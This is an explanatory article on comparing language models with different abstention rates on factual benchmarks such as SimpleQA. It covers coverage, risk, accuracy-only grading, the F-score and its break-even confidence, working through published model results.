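# Comparing language models that abstain at different rates: single scores versus full risk–coverage curves

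## Correct, incorrect and not attempted: the terms and the test

In language model testing, an abstention is a response that gives no answer to the question, such as "I don't know". On the same set of factual questions, some models abstain three times out of four and others less than one time in a hundred, which makes their scores hard to compare. A model may get more answers right because it knows more or just because it guesses more readily, and it may get fewer wrong because it is good at spotting its own mistakes or just because it abstains a lot. Researchers have tried scores that penalise errors, comparisons at equal answer rates, and curves that show a model's performance at every answer rate, but these methods don't always rank the same model first.

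### The terms

A grader marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. C is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly (its correct rate, or plain accuracy), and I is the share it answers incorrectly. The model's coverage, A = C + I, is the share of all questions it answers. It abstains on the remaining share, 1 − A.

Risk is the share of the given answers that are wrong, I / A. Its complement, C / A, is the accuracy among attempted questions. If a model faces 200 questions, answers 120 of them and gets 90 right, then C is 45%, I is 15%, A is 60%, and the risk is 15 / 60, or 25%. People use "error rate" for both the 15% of questions that the model answers wrongly and the 25% of its answers that are wrong. A model that always abstains has zero coverage and, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out, no defined risk.

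The terms "coverage" and "risk" are older than language models. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, defined them for classifiers with a "reject option", an idea they trace to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the reject option to deep networks, with a system that outputs either a label or "don't know". Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, apply coverage and risk to language models.

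An operating point is the pair of coverage and correct rate produced by one fixed way of running a model. Coverage and risk would work equally well as the pair, since C = A × (1 − risk). Native coverage is a model's coverage when the prompt states no scoring rule and no filter removes answers. Anyone can lower coverage below this default by discarding answers.

To withhold answers sensibly, a system needs a confidence score and an acceptance threshold. The confidence score is a number attached to each answer that is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The system withholds any answer that scores below the acceptance threshold. Each threshold gives an operating point, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes how these points trace the risk–coverage curve as the threshold moves from strict to lenient.

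### SimpleQA

Much of the argument about abstention and scoring draws on one benchmark, SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in the autumn of 2024. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a set of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer. One asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Human annotators wrote the questions, linked a web page supporting each answer, and had to avoid questions whose answers could change over time. A second annotator answered each question independently, and the team dropped any question on which the two disagreed.

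The questions also had to be hard. Annotators kept a question only if at least one of four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. SimpleQA scores are therefore low by design, and a model that gets 40% of these questions right may do far better on the questions people ordinarily ask. The filter may also have made the test a little harder for OpenAI's models than for their rivals. To check this, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models and found that they scored low too, which suggests that the questions are hard for models in general but doesn't rule out some bias against OpenAI's models.

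As a last check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions and matched the reference answer on 94.4% of them. After reading the mismatches, the team estimated that about 3% of questions were faulty.

The grader is itself a language model. It sees the question, the reference answer and the response, and returns one of three grades:

- Correct: the response fully contains the reference answer and nothing that contradicts it.
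- Incorrect: the response contradicts the reference answer in any way, even if it hedges.
- Not attempted: the response does not fully give the reference answer, but does not contradict it either.

Under the clause about hedging, expressing doubt doesn't change how an answer is graded. A model that names the wrong footballer is graded incorrect even if it adds that it isn't sure, and a model that names the right one with the same doubt is still graded correct. To avoid being graded incorrect, a model that doesn't know the answer has to refrain from committing to one.

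The boundary between "incorrect" and "not attempted" can be quite fine. The grading prompt, which Wei and colleagues print in full, includes a question whose reference answer is 120k. "100k" is graded incorrect, while "around 100k" counts as not attempted. For a question asking the names of Barack Obama's children, the answer "Malia" alone is incorrect, but an answer that gives Malia and expresses uncertainty about the other daughter's name counts as not attempted. Some of the difference in coverage between two models may therefore come from how their answers are phrased.

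The classification may also depend on the grader. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses by hand, 100 from each bin, and disagreed with only two of the grades, though they say this was not a formal study. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) later looked for responses that the grader marked differently on repeated runs, and found that soft refusals and hedges were among the recurring problems. Their successor benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified*, keeps 1,000 of the questions, after removing faulty reference answers and a good deal of repetition (the original had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities). Its grader marks a response as not attempted if it lists several candidate answers and never settles on one, whereas the original prompt gives such a response as an example of an incorrect answer. The same response can therefore move from I to abstention, which lowers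 both coverage and risk with no change in the model.

Coverage can be repeatable when the grading prompt is fixed. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, an open-source implementation of both tests, includes a rerun of OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano on the 1,000-question set. Coverage was 42.2%, the same as in the original paper, and the correct rate was 10.8%, compared with 10.2% in the paper. One model is weak evidence, but the result suggests that how often a model attempts an answer is not just noise.

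### Three results from 2024

The table below shows three of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested. The values for C, not attempted and I are from their paper, and coverage and risk are calculated from those values. Wei and colleagues don't mention including a scoring rule in the models' prompt or filtering the answers, so these are native coverages.

| Model | Correct (C) | Not attempted | Incorrect (I) | Coverage (A) | Risk (I / A) |
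|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 1.0% | 60.8% | 99.0% | 61.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 35.0% | 36.1% | 65.0% | 55.5% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% | 90.8% | 53.0% |

(The paper also prints an accuracy among attempted questions, which for GPT-4o reads 38.0%. That must be a slip. The figure can never be lower than the correct rate, and 38.2 / 99.0 is 38.6%.)

All three models were superseded long ago, and their numbers are now useful only for illustrating the arithmetic. But models still differ in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues recorded a coverage of 35.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 97.0% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Models from the same company also differ. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 94.6% of the questions, while the smaller GPT-5 Mini answered 40.4%. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less on factual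 questions than Mythos 5 did, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

### The coverage–correct plane

We can plot each operating point as a dot, with coverage A on the horizontal axis and the correct rate C on the vertical axis. Since C can't exceed A, no dot lies above the diagonal C = A, where every answer given is right. The vertical gap between a dot and the diagonal is the incorrect rate I. The horizontal distance from the dot to the right-hand edge, where A = 100%, is the share of abstentions. A model that always abstains sits at the origin, even though its risk is undefined.

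Models with the same accuracy lie on a horizontal line in the plane. GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini, two smaller models from the same 2024 results, come close to this, with correct rates of 8.6% and 8.1%. Comparing them by accuracy alone would miss how much their error rates differ. With coverages of 99.1% and 71.5%, GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of the questions incorrectly and o1-mini 63.4%.

A model's accuracy among attempted questions, C / A, is the slope of the line from the origin to its dot, so models with the same C / A lie on the same line. The steeper the line, the lower the risk. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus are almost on the same line because both got about 39% of their attempted questions right (calculated from the published figures). But Claude 3 Opus attempted 60.4% of the questions and got 23.5% of all questions right, while GPT-4o attempted 99.0% and got 38.2% of all questions right.

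These lines through the origin also show the effect of withholding answers at random. If a model withholds a random half of its answers, C and I both halve, on average, and its dot moves halfway along its line to the origin. The model makes half as many errors but is no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues raise this as an objection to judging models by the share of questions they get wrong.

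In the plane, GPT-4o is at (99.0, 38.2), Claude 3.5 Sonnet at (65.0, 28.9) and o1-preview at (90.8, 42.7). OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes the ideal model as one that answers as many questions correctly as possible while keeping incorrect answers to a minimum. At these settings, o1-preview does better than GPT-4o on both criteria. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are harder to rank, because GPT-4o gets 9.3 percentage points more of the questions right, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 24.7 points fewer of them wrong and has a lower risk.

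We would like to know which of two models would do better if both answered equally often. Zhang and colleagues give an invented example in which one model answers 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first looks far more reliable, but the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

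From the published figures, we can calculate how Claude 3.5 Sonnet could match GPT-4o's share of correct answers if it also had to answer 99% of the questions. It would have to answer another 34% of the questions and get about 27% of those right (9.3 of the 34 percentage points). Because it chose to skip these questions, we would expect it to be less accurate on them than its usual 44%, but we can't tell from the table how much less.

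If GPT-4o instead had to cut its coverage to 65% and dropped answers at random, its correct rate would fall to about 25.1%, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 28.9%. With a useful confidence score, it would lose fewer right answers. It would match Claude 3.5 Sonnet if 27% of the withheld answers were right, and exceed it if the share were lower. The 27% appears in both cases because it is the slope of the line between the two models' points, but the two conditions concern different models and different answers, so either could hold without the other. With only one point per model, we can't tell whether GPT-4o would be better at 65% coverage and Claude 3.5 Sonnet better at 99%, the reverse of what their native coverage rates would suggest.

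## Why a ranking by accuracy alone rewards guessing

The simplest way to compare models with different coverages is to ignore coverage and rank them by their correct rate, C. Wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so guessing when unsure can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

### The proof

Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, so the expected score for answering is p. Abstaining also earns 0, so answering has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero, even if p is only 1%. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the example of a stranger's birthday. A random date has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores 0.

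Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a general version, which they call Observation 1. Their test-taker doesn't know which answers the grader will accept, but has a probability in mind for each possible answer key. Under every key, abstentions score 0 and at least one actual answer scores 1. The proof then goes as follows:

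1. For each possible answer, take the probability that it scores 1. Because some answer scores 1 under every key, these probabilities add up to at least 1.
2. The list of possible answers is finite, so the probabilities can't all be zero. If there are n possible answers, at least one of them has a probability of 1/n or more.
3. That answer has a positive expected score, while every abstention has an expected score of 0. The best response is therefore never an abstention.

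*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the same paper, calls this proof trivial, but the proof relies on several assumptions. Abstaining must always score 0, which isn't true of every test. The Bias Benchmark for QA, for example, describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, so abstaining earns credit. The test-taker must also know that the grading is right-or-wrong, care only about its expected score, and lose nothing by answering.

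Observation 1 identifies the best strategy for a test-taker, but it doesn't predict what a particular model will do. A model given only a question has no information about how its answer will be scored, and it need not maximise its score. Many models abstain on SimpleQA even though doing so lowers their accuracy.

The incentive to guess works mainly through developers, who use benchmark scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms. If a change makes a model more cautious, its accuracy tends to fall, which gives the developer a reason to drop the change. When Kalai and colleagues used a filter to withhold inconsistent answers in tests of four frontier models, every model made fewer errors but also had lower accuracy.

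In a hypothetical 100-question test, model X answers 50 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Model Y can reliably answer only 45 but guesses on the other 55. Y ties with X on accuracy if one guess in eleven is right. If six guesses are right, Y ranks higher, with 51% accuracy to X's 50%, even though it gives 49 wrong answers and X gives none. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, random guessing would get about 14 of the 55 right, and Y would lead by about nine points.

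### Ten influential evaluations

The proof would matter little if few important tests worked this way, so Kalai and colleagues reviewed the tests behind four popular leaderboards. HELM Capabilities, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard combine tests that other people built. SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam each rank models on a test of their own. HELM Capabilities has five tests and the Open LLM Leaderboard has six, but they share three, so the four leaderboards use ten different tests in all.

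| Evaluation | Task | Leaderboard | Right-or-wrong grading | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | HELM, Open LLM | Yes | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects, multiple choice | HELM, Open LLM | Yes | None |
| IFEval | Following explicit writing instructions | HELM, Open LLM | Yes | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | HELM | Yes | None |
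| WildBench | Requests from real users | HELM | No | Partial |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks | Open LLM | Yes | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Open LLM | Yes | None |
| MuSR | Multistep reasoning, multiple choice | Open LLM | Yes | None |
| SWE-bench | Fixing faults in software | Its own | Yes | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert-level academic questions | Its own | Yes | None |

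Nine of the ten benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, though IFEval adds up several such checks for each response. On SWE-bench, a model gets the same score for responding that it can't fix a bug as for submitting a broken fix.

The exception, WildBench, has a language model rate each response from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, and 5 or 6 to a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" may therefore get a few points, but fewer than a partly invented answer, so guessing can still raise a model's score.

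Several of the other tests also use a language model as the grader, for instance to decide whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept wrong answers, especially long ones. A model can then earn a point by guessing even when it has no chance of being right.

The review covers the best-known tests rather than a random sample. According to Stanford CRFM's *HELM Capabilities* (2025), the wider HELM project contains hundreds of evaluations beyond those on this leaderboard. Some of these give credit for "I don't know", including the bias benchmark with the bombing question. But developers mostly quote the well-known tests. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

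Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, which measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its actual success rate, but this doesn't measure how often the model gives false answers. As Kalai and colleagues explain, a model that got every question wrong with 0% stated confidence would have a perfect calibration error of zero, while a model that got every question right with 0% stated confidence would have an error of 100%.

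Evidence of change since then is patchy. The review appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 but describes the HELM and Humanity's Last Exam leaderboards as of June 2025. Updates to the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped in 2025, so its scoring will not change.

Outside these four leaderboards, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, does count wrong answers against a model in one part of its Intelligence Index. Version 4.3 of the index, released in September 2026, gave a 10% weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to avoiding hallucinations on the same test. Version 5.0.1 keeps both weights, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It gives another 10% to a 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam, where only a correct first attempt scores, so abstaining still scores the same as a wrong answer.

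Developers still report plain accuracy. The model card for Upstage's *Solar Open2 250B* gives one score each for MMLU-Pro (86.2), a version of GPQA (86.3) and Humanity's Last Exam (28.8). A reader can't tell from the 28.8 alone whether the model answered the other 71% of the questions wrongly or declined some of them.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini

Results from two small OpenAI models show how much guessing can affect a ranking. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or have worked for OpenAI, ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on all of SimpleQA under two conditions. In the first, the prompt contained only the question. This is a closed rubric, where the prompt doesn't state how errors and abstentions are scored. The second used an open rubric with no penalty for errors, and the prompt stated that abstaining would earn nothing and asked for a best guess. The table gives the published shares, with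 coverage and risk calculated from them.

| Model | Prompt | Correct (C) | Incorrect (I) | Not attempted | Coverage (A) | Risk (I / A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 56.5% |
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | 98.5% | 77.9% |
| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | 99.5% | 79.7% |

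When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini's accuracy was 4.6 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess instead of abstaining, GPT-5-mini led by 1.6 points. Both differences were statistically significant (P < 0.01). o4-mini most likely led at first only because it answered more questions.

When GPT-5-mini guessed more often, its coverage rose by 61.7 points and its correct rate by 5.8 points. If its other answers stayed the same, about 9% of the extra answers were right (5.8 / 61.7). That is a poor success rate, but GPT-5-mini needed to get only about 8% of its extra answers right (4.6 / 60.6) to match o4-mini's original accuracy at o4-mini's original coverage.

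The 9% also shows that GPT-5-mini had mostly skipped questions it would have got wrong. It had got 43.5% of its original answers right. If it had been abstaining at random, we would expect an overall accuracy of about 43% when it answered nearly everything, but its actual accuracy was 21.8%.

But the 9% is an estimate, because the instruction to guess may also have changed GPT-5-mini's other answers. If it lost two points on questions it had already been answering, the new answers must have added 7.8 points, which means about 13% of them were right. If it gained two points on those questions, only about 6% of the new answers were right.

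The o4-mini results show that this problem occurs in practice. When told to guess, the model answered about 2 percentage points more of the questions, but its correct rate fell by 0.4 points. Answering extra questions can't reduce the number of right answers, so some previously right answers must have become wrong, either because of the new prompt or through ordinary variation between runs.

OpenAI published different figures for this comparison in September 2025, taken from its GPT-5 system card. In these, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The order on accuracy is the same, but o4-mini leads by only two percentage points.

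The 2026 figures come from a new run. Kalai and colleagues used both models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, with its default settings. They don't say why the results differ, but greater caution in the new run can't be the whole explanation. o4-mini had almost the same coverage in both sets of figures, but it got 24% of the questions right in the older figures and 20.6% in the newer ones. GPT-5-mini attempted about 11 percentage points more of the questions in the older figures and got 6 points more right. That is equivalent to getting over half of the extra questions right, although we would expect it to do worse on questions it was less sure of than on the rest. Both models seem to have been more accurate in the older runs, perhaps because they reasoned more before answering.

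### Making every model answer

One remedy is to tell all the models to guess, as in the second half of that experiment, then compare their accuracy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has done this on SimpleQA Verified since 27 August 2026 by adding a short instruction after each question. The instruction begins with "This is a guessing game, not a test". In it, Epoch AI tells the model that there is no penalty for being wrong and that an uncertain guess is more useful than "I don't know", and asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI and another group, Generality Labs, chose the wording after testing nine instructions, and the question alone, on 12 models.

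Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Since a model can't get more questions right than it answers, Haiku's accuracy could not have been above 18%, or Sonnet's above 36%, regardless of how many questions they could have answered correctly. With the instruction, abstentions fell from an average of 15% to under 1% across the models that Epoch AI retested. Epoch AI retired the old scores and now reports the plain share of correct answers.

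This removes most of the advantage of guessing, because every model guesses. In the coverage–correct plane, all the dots move to the right-hand edge, where I = 1 − C. A model with more right answers must then have fewer wrong ones, so there is no longer a trade-off between the two.

A test that forces a model to answer every question doesn't measure whether the model can identify its own mistakes. Suppose two hypothetical models both score 40 out of 100 on such a test, and each may then withhold half its answers. The first withholds 48 wrong answers and 2 right ones, which leaves 38 right and 12 wrong, a risk of 24%. The second can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so it withholds 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and its risk stays at 60%.

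GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, for example, are 1.6 points apart on accuracy when told to guess, and both give wrong answers to more than three-quarters of the questions. Someone who asks them a question without that instruction will see a much larger difference, because o4-mini will usually answer and GPT-5-mini will often say it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests with no stated scoring rule are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely tell a model how confident it should be before answering.

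Forced-answer accuracy is therefore a reasonable measure of how much a model can recall. Epoch AI uses it in roughly this way, as one input to its index of overall capabilities. The score still includes some lucky guesses, and it may depend on the prompt. A model told that it is playing a guessing game might take less care over questions it could have answered properly.

### If accuracy keeps rising

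Models have less to gain from guessing as they improve, though this doesn't necessarily make the problem irrelevant. A model that starts guessing can raise its accuracy by at most 1 − A, the share of questions it used to skip, and this share shrinks as the model learns to answer more of them. A model that was always right would never have to choose between guessing and abstaining. OpenAI accepts part of this argument, saying that some models get close to 100% on simple tests such as SimpleQA.

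Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy can't reach 100% in general, because some questions have no answer that the model could find. Examples include questions about birthdays that nobody has published and questions that are impossible to answer. Web search would not change this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that its proof applies to any language model, including one that can look things up, and that right-or-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing.

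This reply is stronger as a point about how models behave in use than as one about rankings. Tests like SimpleQA include only questions with known answers, so unpublished birthdays don't appear on them. If someone added unanswerable questions and marked "nobody knows" as correct, abstaining would score a point and Observation 1 would no longer apply to those questions. But a model trained and selected on answerable questions may learn to guess, and then also guess when a user asks about something nobody could know.

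Rankings by accuracy will probably keep rewarding guessing, because researchers replace tests that have become too easy. Humanity's Last Exam exists because the best models had nearly perfect scores on many older tests. Upstage's model card lists scores on it from 11.4% to 32.3% for six models, which leaves many questions to guess at. If future tests are equally hard when they appear, guessing will affect rankings on those tests too.

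Guessing can also determine which model ranks higher when scores are very high, because the gaps between models are then small. For example, one model might answer 96% of the questions correctly and abstain on the rest, while another answers 95% correctly without guessing, guesses on the rest and gets 30% of those right. The second model ranks higher, with 96.5% accuracy against 96%, even though it answers 3.5% of the questions wrongly and the first gives no wrong answers.

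Faulty questions can also reward guessing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review that found invalid questions in several widely used tests, at rates from 2% in MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. If the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that detects the error and abstains scores 0, while a model that guesses can score 1 by matching the official answer.

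## What SimpleQA's F-score rewards

Reports of SimpleQA results often lead with accuracy, although Kalai and colleagues note that the benchmark's creators intended otherwise. Wei and colleagues proposed an F-score, a single score that combines how many questions a model gets right with how often it is right when it answers.

### The formula

The F-score is the harmonic mean of the correct rate, C, and the accuracy among attempted questions, C / A. The harmonic mean of two numbers is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it is always closer to the smaller number than to the larger one. The formula simplifies to:

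F = 2 / (1/C + A/C) = 2C / (1 + A)

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, had a correct rate of 28.9% and a coverage of 65.0%, so its F-score was 57.8 / 165, or 35.0%. If a model answers every question, its F-score equals its correct rate. If it never answers, the simplified formula gives a score of zero.

Wei and colleagues show how different two models with the same F-score can be. A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that is right on 80% of the questions it attempts needs to get only 19% of all questions right (18.5% exactly) for the same score. This second model attempts about 24% of the questions and answers fewer than 5% of all questions incorrectly, compared with 70% for the first.

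The formula also limits how much F can reward a model for avoiding errors. For a given C, the score is lowest when the model answers everything, which gives F = C, and highest when it makes no errors, which gives F = 2C / (1 + C). F is therefore always less than twice the model's accuracy. For example, a model that gets 10% of the questions right and abstains on the rest has an F-score of 18.2%, which ranks it below a model that gets 20% right and 80% wrong, whose F-score is 20%.

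Among the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested, the four most accurate rank in the same order by F-score as by accuracy. GPT-4o-mini, which almost never abstained, drops from fifth by accuracy to seventh by F-score. Claude 3 Sonnet answered only 5.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 8.6% for GPT-4o-mini, but its F-score is higher, at 9.2% compared with 8.6%.

### Precision and recall

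The F-score is modeled on the F1 score used in search and classification, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A spam filter's precision is the share of flagged messages that are spam, and its recall is the share of all spam that it flags. Wei and colleagues describe C / A as similar to precision and C as similar to recall, but say neither is exactly the same.

The larger difference is in recall. A filter that flags every message has a recall of 100% because it can't miss any spam, but when a model answers every question, C stays below 100% because many of its answers are wrong. For a closer match to recall, we could divide C by K, the share of questions the model would get right if it answered them all. The score would then be 2C / (K + A).

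That version would measure only how well a model separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that could correctly answer only one question in a hundred, and attempted only that one, would score 100%. SimpleQA's version has 1 in place of K, so the same model scores about 2%. Its F-score therefore depends on how many questions a model can answer correctly as well as on which ones it attempts.

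Wei and colleagues also write the score as 2c / (2c + 2i + n), where c is the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and n the number of questions not attempted. A wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator and an abstention adds 1, so abstaining lowers the score compared with not being asked the question, but by less than a wrong answer does.

### When a guess raises the score

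In an appendix, Wei and colleagues explain that under the F-score, a model that is at least 50% sure of an answer always gains by giving it, however harmful a mistake might be. They credit Adam Kalai, later the first author of the *Nature* paper on accuracy and hallucination, with pointing out this weakness.

Suppose the model faces one more question and has a 50% chance of getting it right. If it abstains, the denominator rises by 1 and the numerator stays the same. If it answers, the denominator rises by 2 whether the answer is right or wrong, and the numerator rises by 2 if the answer is right, so by 1 on average. Answering is better if:

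(2c + 1) / (2c + 2i + n + 2) > 2c / (2c + 2i + n + 1)

Multiplying out reduces this to 2i + n + 1 > 0, which is always true. The paper's main text adds the condition that the model's performance is below 50%, but the proof holds without it.

Because the inequality holds with room to spare, a model can also gain from guesses that it is less than 50% sure of. To find the exact break-even confidence, t, suppose a test has N questions, of which the model has attempted a and got c right. Its F-score is 2c / (N + a). If it attempts one more question with probability p of being right, its expected score becomes 2(c + p) / (N + a + 1). This is higher than before if:

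p > c / (N + a) = F / 2

The break-even confidence t is therefore half the model's current F-score. F can't exceed 100%, so t can't exceed 50%, and it reaches 50% only for a perfect model.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's F-score of 35.0% gives a break-even confidence of 17.5%. The model abstained on 35% of the questions. If it had answered those questions too and got a fifth of them right, its F-score would have risen to 35.9%. Its correct rate would have risen by 7 points and its incorrect rate by 28, from 36.1% to 64.1%.

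A constructed example shows where the best stopping point lies. A model is given 100 questions, and its confidence on each equals its chance of being right. That chance is 90% on 20 questions, 50% on another 20, 25% on another 20, and 5% on the remaining 40. The model answers the questions in order of confidence, starting with the highest.

| Questions answered | Coverage (A) | Correct (C) | Incorrect (I) | F | Break-even (F / 2) |
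|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% only | 20% | 18% | 2% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| 50% and above | 40% | 28% | 12% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
| 25% and above | 60% | 33% | 27% | 41.3% | 20.6% |
| All | 100% | 35% | 65% | 35.0% | 17.5% |

The model gets its highest F-score by answering the first 60 questions. Answering the last 20 of these adds three wrong answers for every right one, but it still raises F because their 25% accuracy is above the break-even of 20%. Answering the remaining 40 would lower F because their accuracy is only 5%.

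This rule follows a known result about F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that if a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the highest F1 it can reach. The proof concerns ordinary precision and recall, but the same reasoning works for SimpleQA's version, because replacing K with 1 changes only a constant in the denominator that doesn't depend on how many questions the model answers.

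A suitable threshold can exist even if the probabilities are inaccurate. According to *Optimizing F-measure* (2012), any score that ranks cases in the same order as their true probabilities can give the best result with the right threshold. A model that assigns 90% probability to answers that are right only 60% of the time can still reach its best F-score if the answers it gives higher probabilities are more often right.

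Lipton and colleagues point out that the threshold depends on the whole batch of cases. In one of their examples, a case with a 10% probability of being positive counts as positive if every other case in the batch is less likely to be positive. If all the others have a probability of 50% and the batch is large, the best F1 is close to 2/3, and the same case would need a probability above 1/3 to count as positive.

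A guess made with the same confidence can therefore raise a language model's F-score on a hard test and lower it on an easy one. Scores on SimpleQA are low, so guessing there can raise the F-score even when the model's confidence is low. A model with an F-score of 90% on an easier test would need to be more than 45% sure for a guess to raise its score.

They also show that a classifier that can't distinguish between cases maximises F1 by marking every case as positive. Similarly, a language model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones maximises its F-score by answering every question. If it withheld a random half of its answers, its F-score would fall by a third.

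### Ties in the coverage–correct plane

We can rearrange the formula to C = (F / 2) × (1 + A). For any fixed F, this is a straight line in the coverage–correct plane with a slope of F / 2. All such lines meet at A = −1, C = 0, which is only a geometric aid because no model can have negative coverage. Two models have the same F exactly when their points lie on the same line.

At the right-hand edge, where A = 100%, the height of the line is F. A model with an F-score of 35% therefore has the same score as one that answers every question and gets 35% right.

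The line of equal F-score through any dot is steeper than the horizontal line of equal accuracy and shallower than the line of equal C / A. A model that answers more questions has to get some of the extra ones right to keep its F-score, but it can get a smaller share of them right than of the questions it already attempted.

The slope also implies a price for errors. Let L be the penalty, meaning the points lost for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. With a fixed penalty, answering pays when the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L). If we set this equal to F / 2, the implied penalty is:

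L = F / (2 − F)

A model with an F-score of 10% loses about 0.05 points for a wrong answer. The loss rises to 0.21 points at 35%, 0.54 at 70%, and a full point at 100%. Weak models, whose guesses are most often wrong, therefore lose the least for each wrong guess. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary decisions with penalties for mistakes, where the threshold depends only on the penalty for each type of mistake, not on how well the classifier does on everything else.

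A similar rule applies when we compare two models. A model that answers more questions than its rival gets a higher F-score if and only if the number of extra right answers, divided by the number of extra questions it attempts, is more than half the rival's F-score. The same ratio can therefore be enough to beat a rival with a low F-score but not one with a high F-score.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini again

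When the prompt contained only the question, o4-mini led GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but the F-score reverses their order. From the shares that Kalai and colleagues published, we can calculate:

- GPT-5-mini: F = 2 × 16.0 / 136.8 = 23.4%
- o4-mini: F = 2 × 20.6 / 197.4 = 20.9%

o4-mini attempted 60.6 points more of the questions. To match GPT-5-mini's F-score, it would have needed a correct rate about 7.1 points higher (11.7% of 60.6), but its lead was only 4.6 points. The earlier figures in OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* give the same reversal, with F-scores of about 29.7% for GPT-5-mini and 24.1% for o4-mini.

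The same models were also told to guess, and those results provide a rough test of the break-even rule. GPT-5-mini's net gain in right answers was about 9% of its extra attempts, below its break-even confidence of 11.7%. Its accuracy rose, but its F-score fell from 23.4% to 22.0%, as the rule predicts. Its F-score was still higher than o4-mini's, which was about 20%, so the prompt changed the order of the two models on accuracy but not on F.

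GPT-5-mini might have scored higher than 23.4% by guessing on only some of the questions it had skipped. The 9% is an average, and it would probably do better on the skipped questions it was most confident about. If it had answered another 20% of all the questions and got 18% of those right, its F-score would have been 25.0%. The published figures don't show whether such a group of questions exists.

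### SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues kept the same F-score as the final metric for SimpleQA Verified. The table gives their September 2025 results for all 13 models. The incorrect rates and break-even confidences are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | F | Correct (C) | Coverage (A) | Incorrect (I) | Break-even (F / 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6% | 55.3% | 98.9% | 43.6% | 27.8% |
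| GPT-5 | 52.3% | 50.9% | 94.6% | 43.7% | 26.2% |
| o3 | 51.9% | 51.6% | 99.3% | 47.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.9% | 39.8% | 99.3% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 34.4% | 97.0% | 62.6% | 17.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 33.3% | 32.7% | 96.4% | 63.7% | 16.7% |
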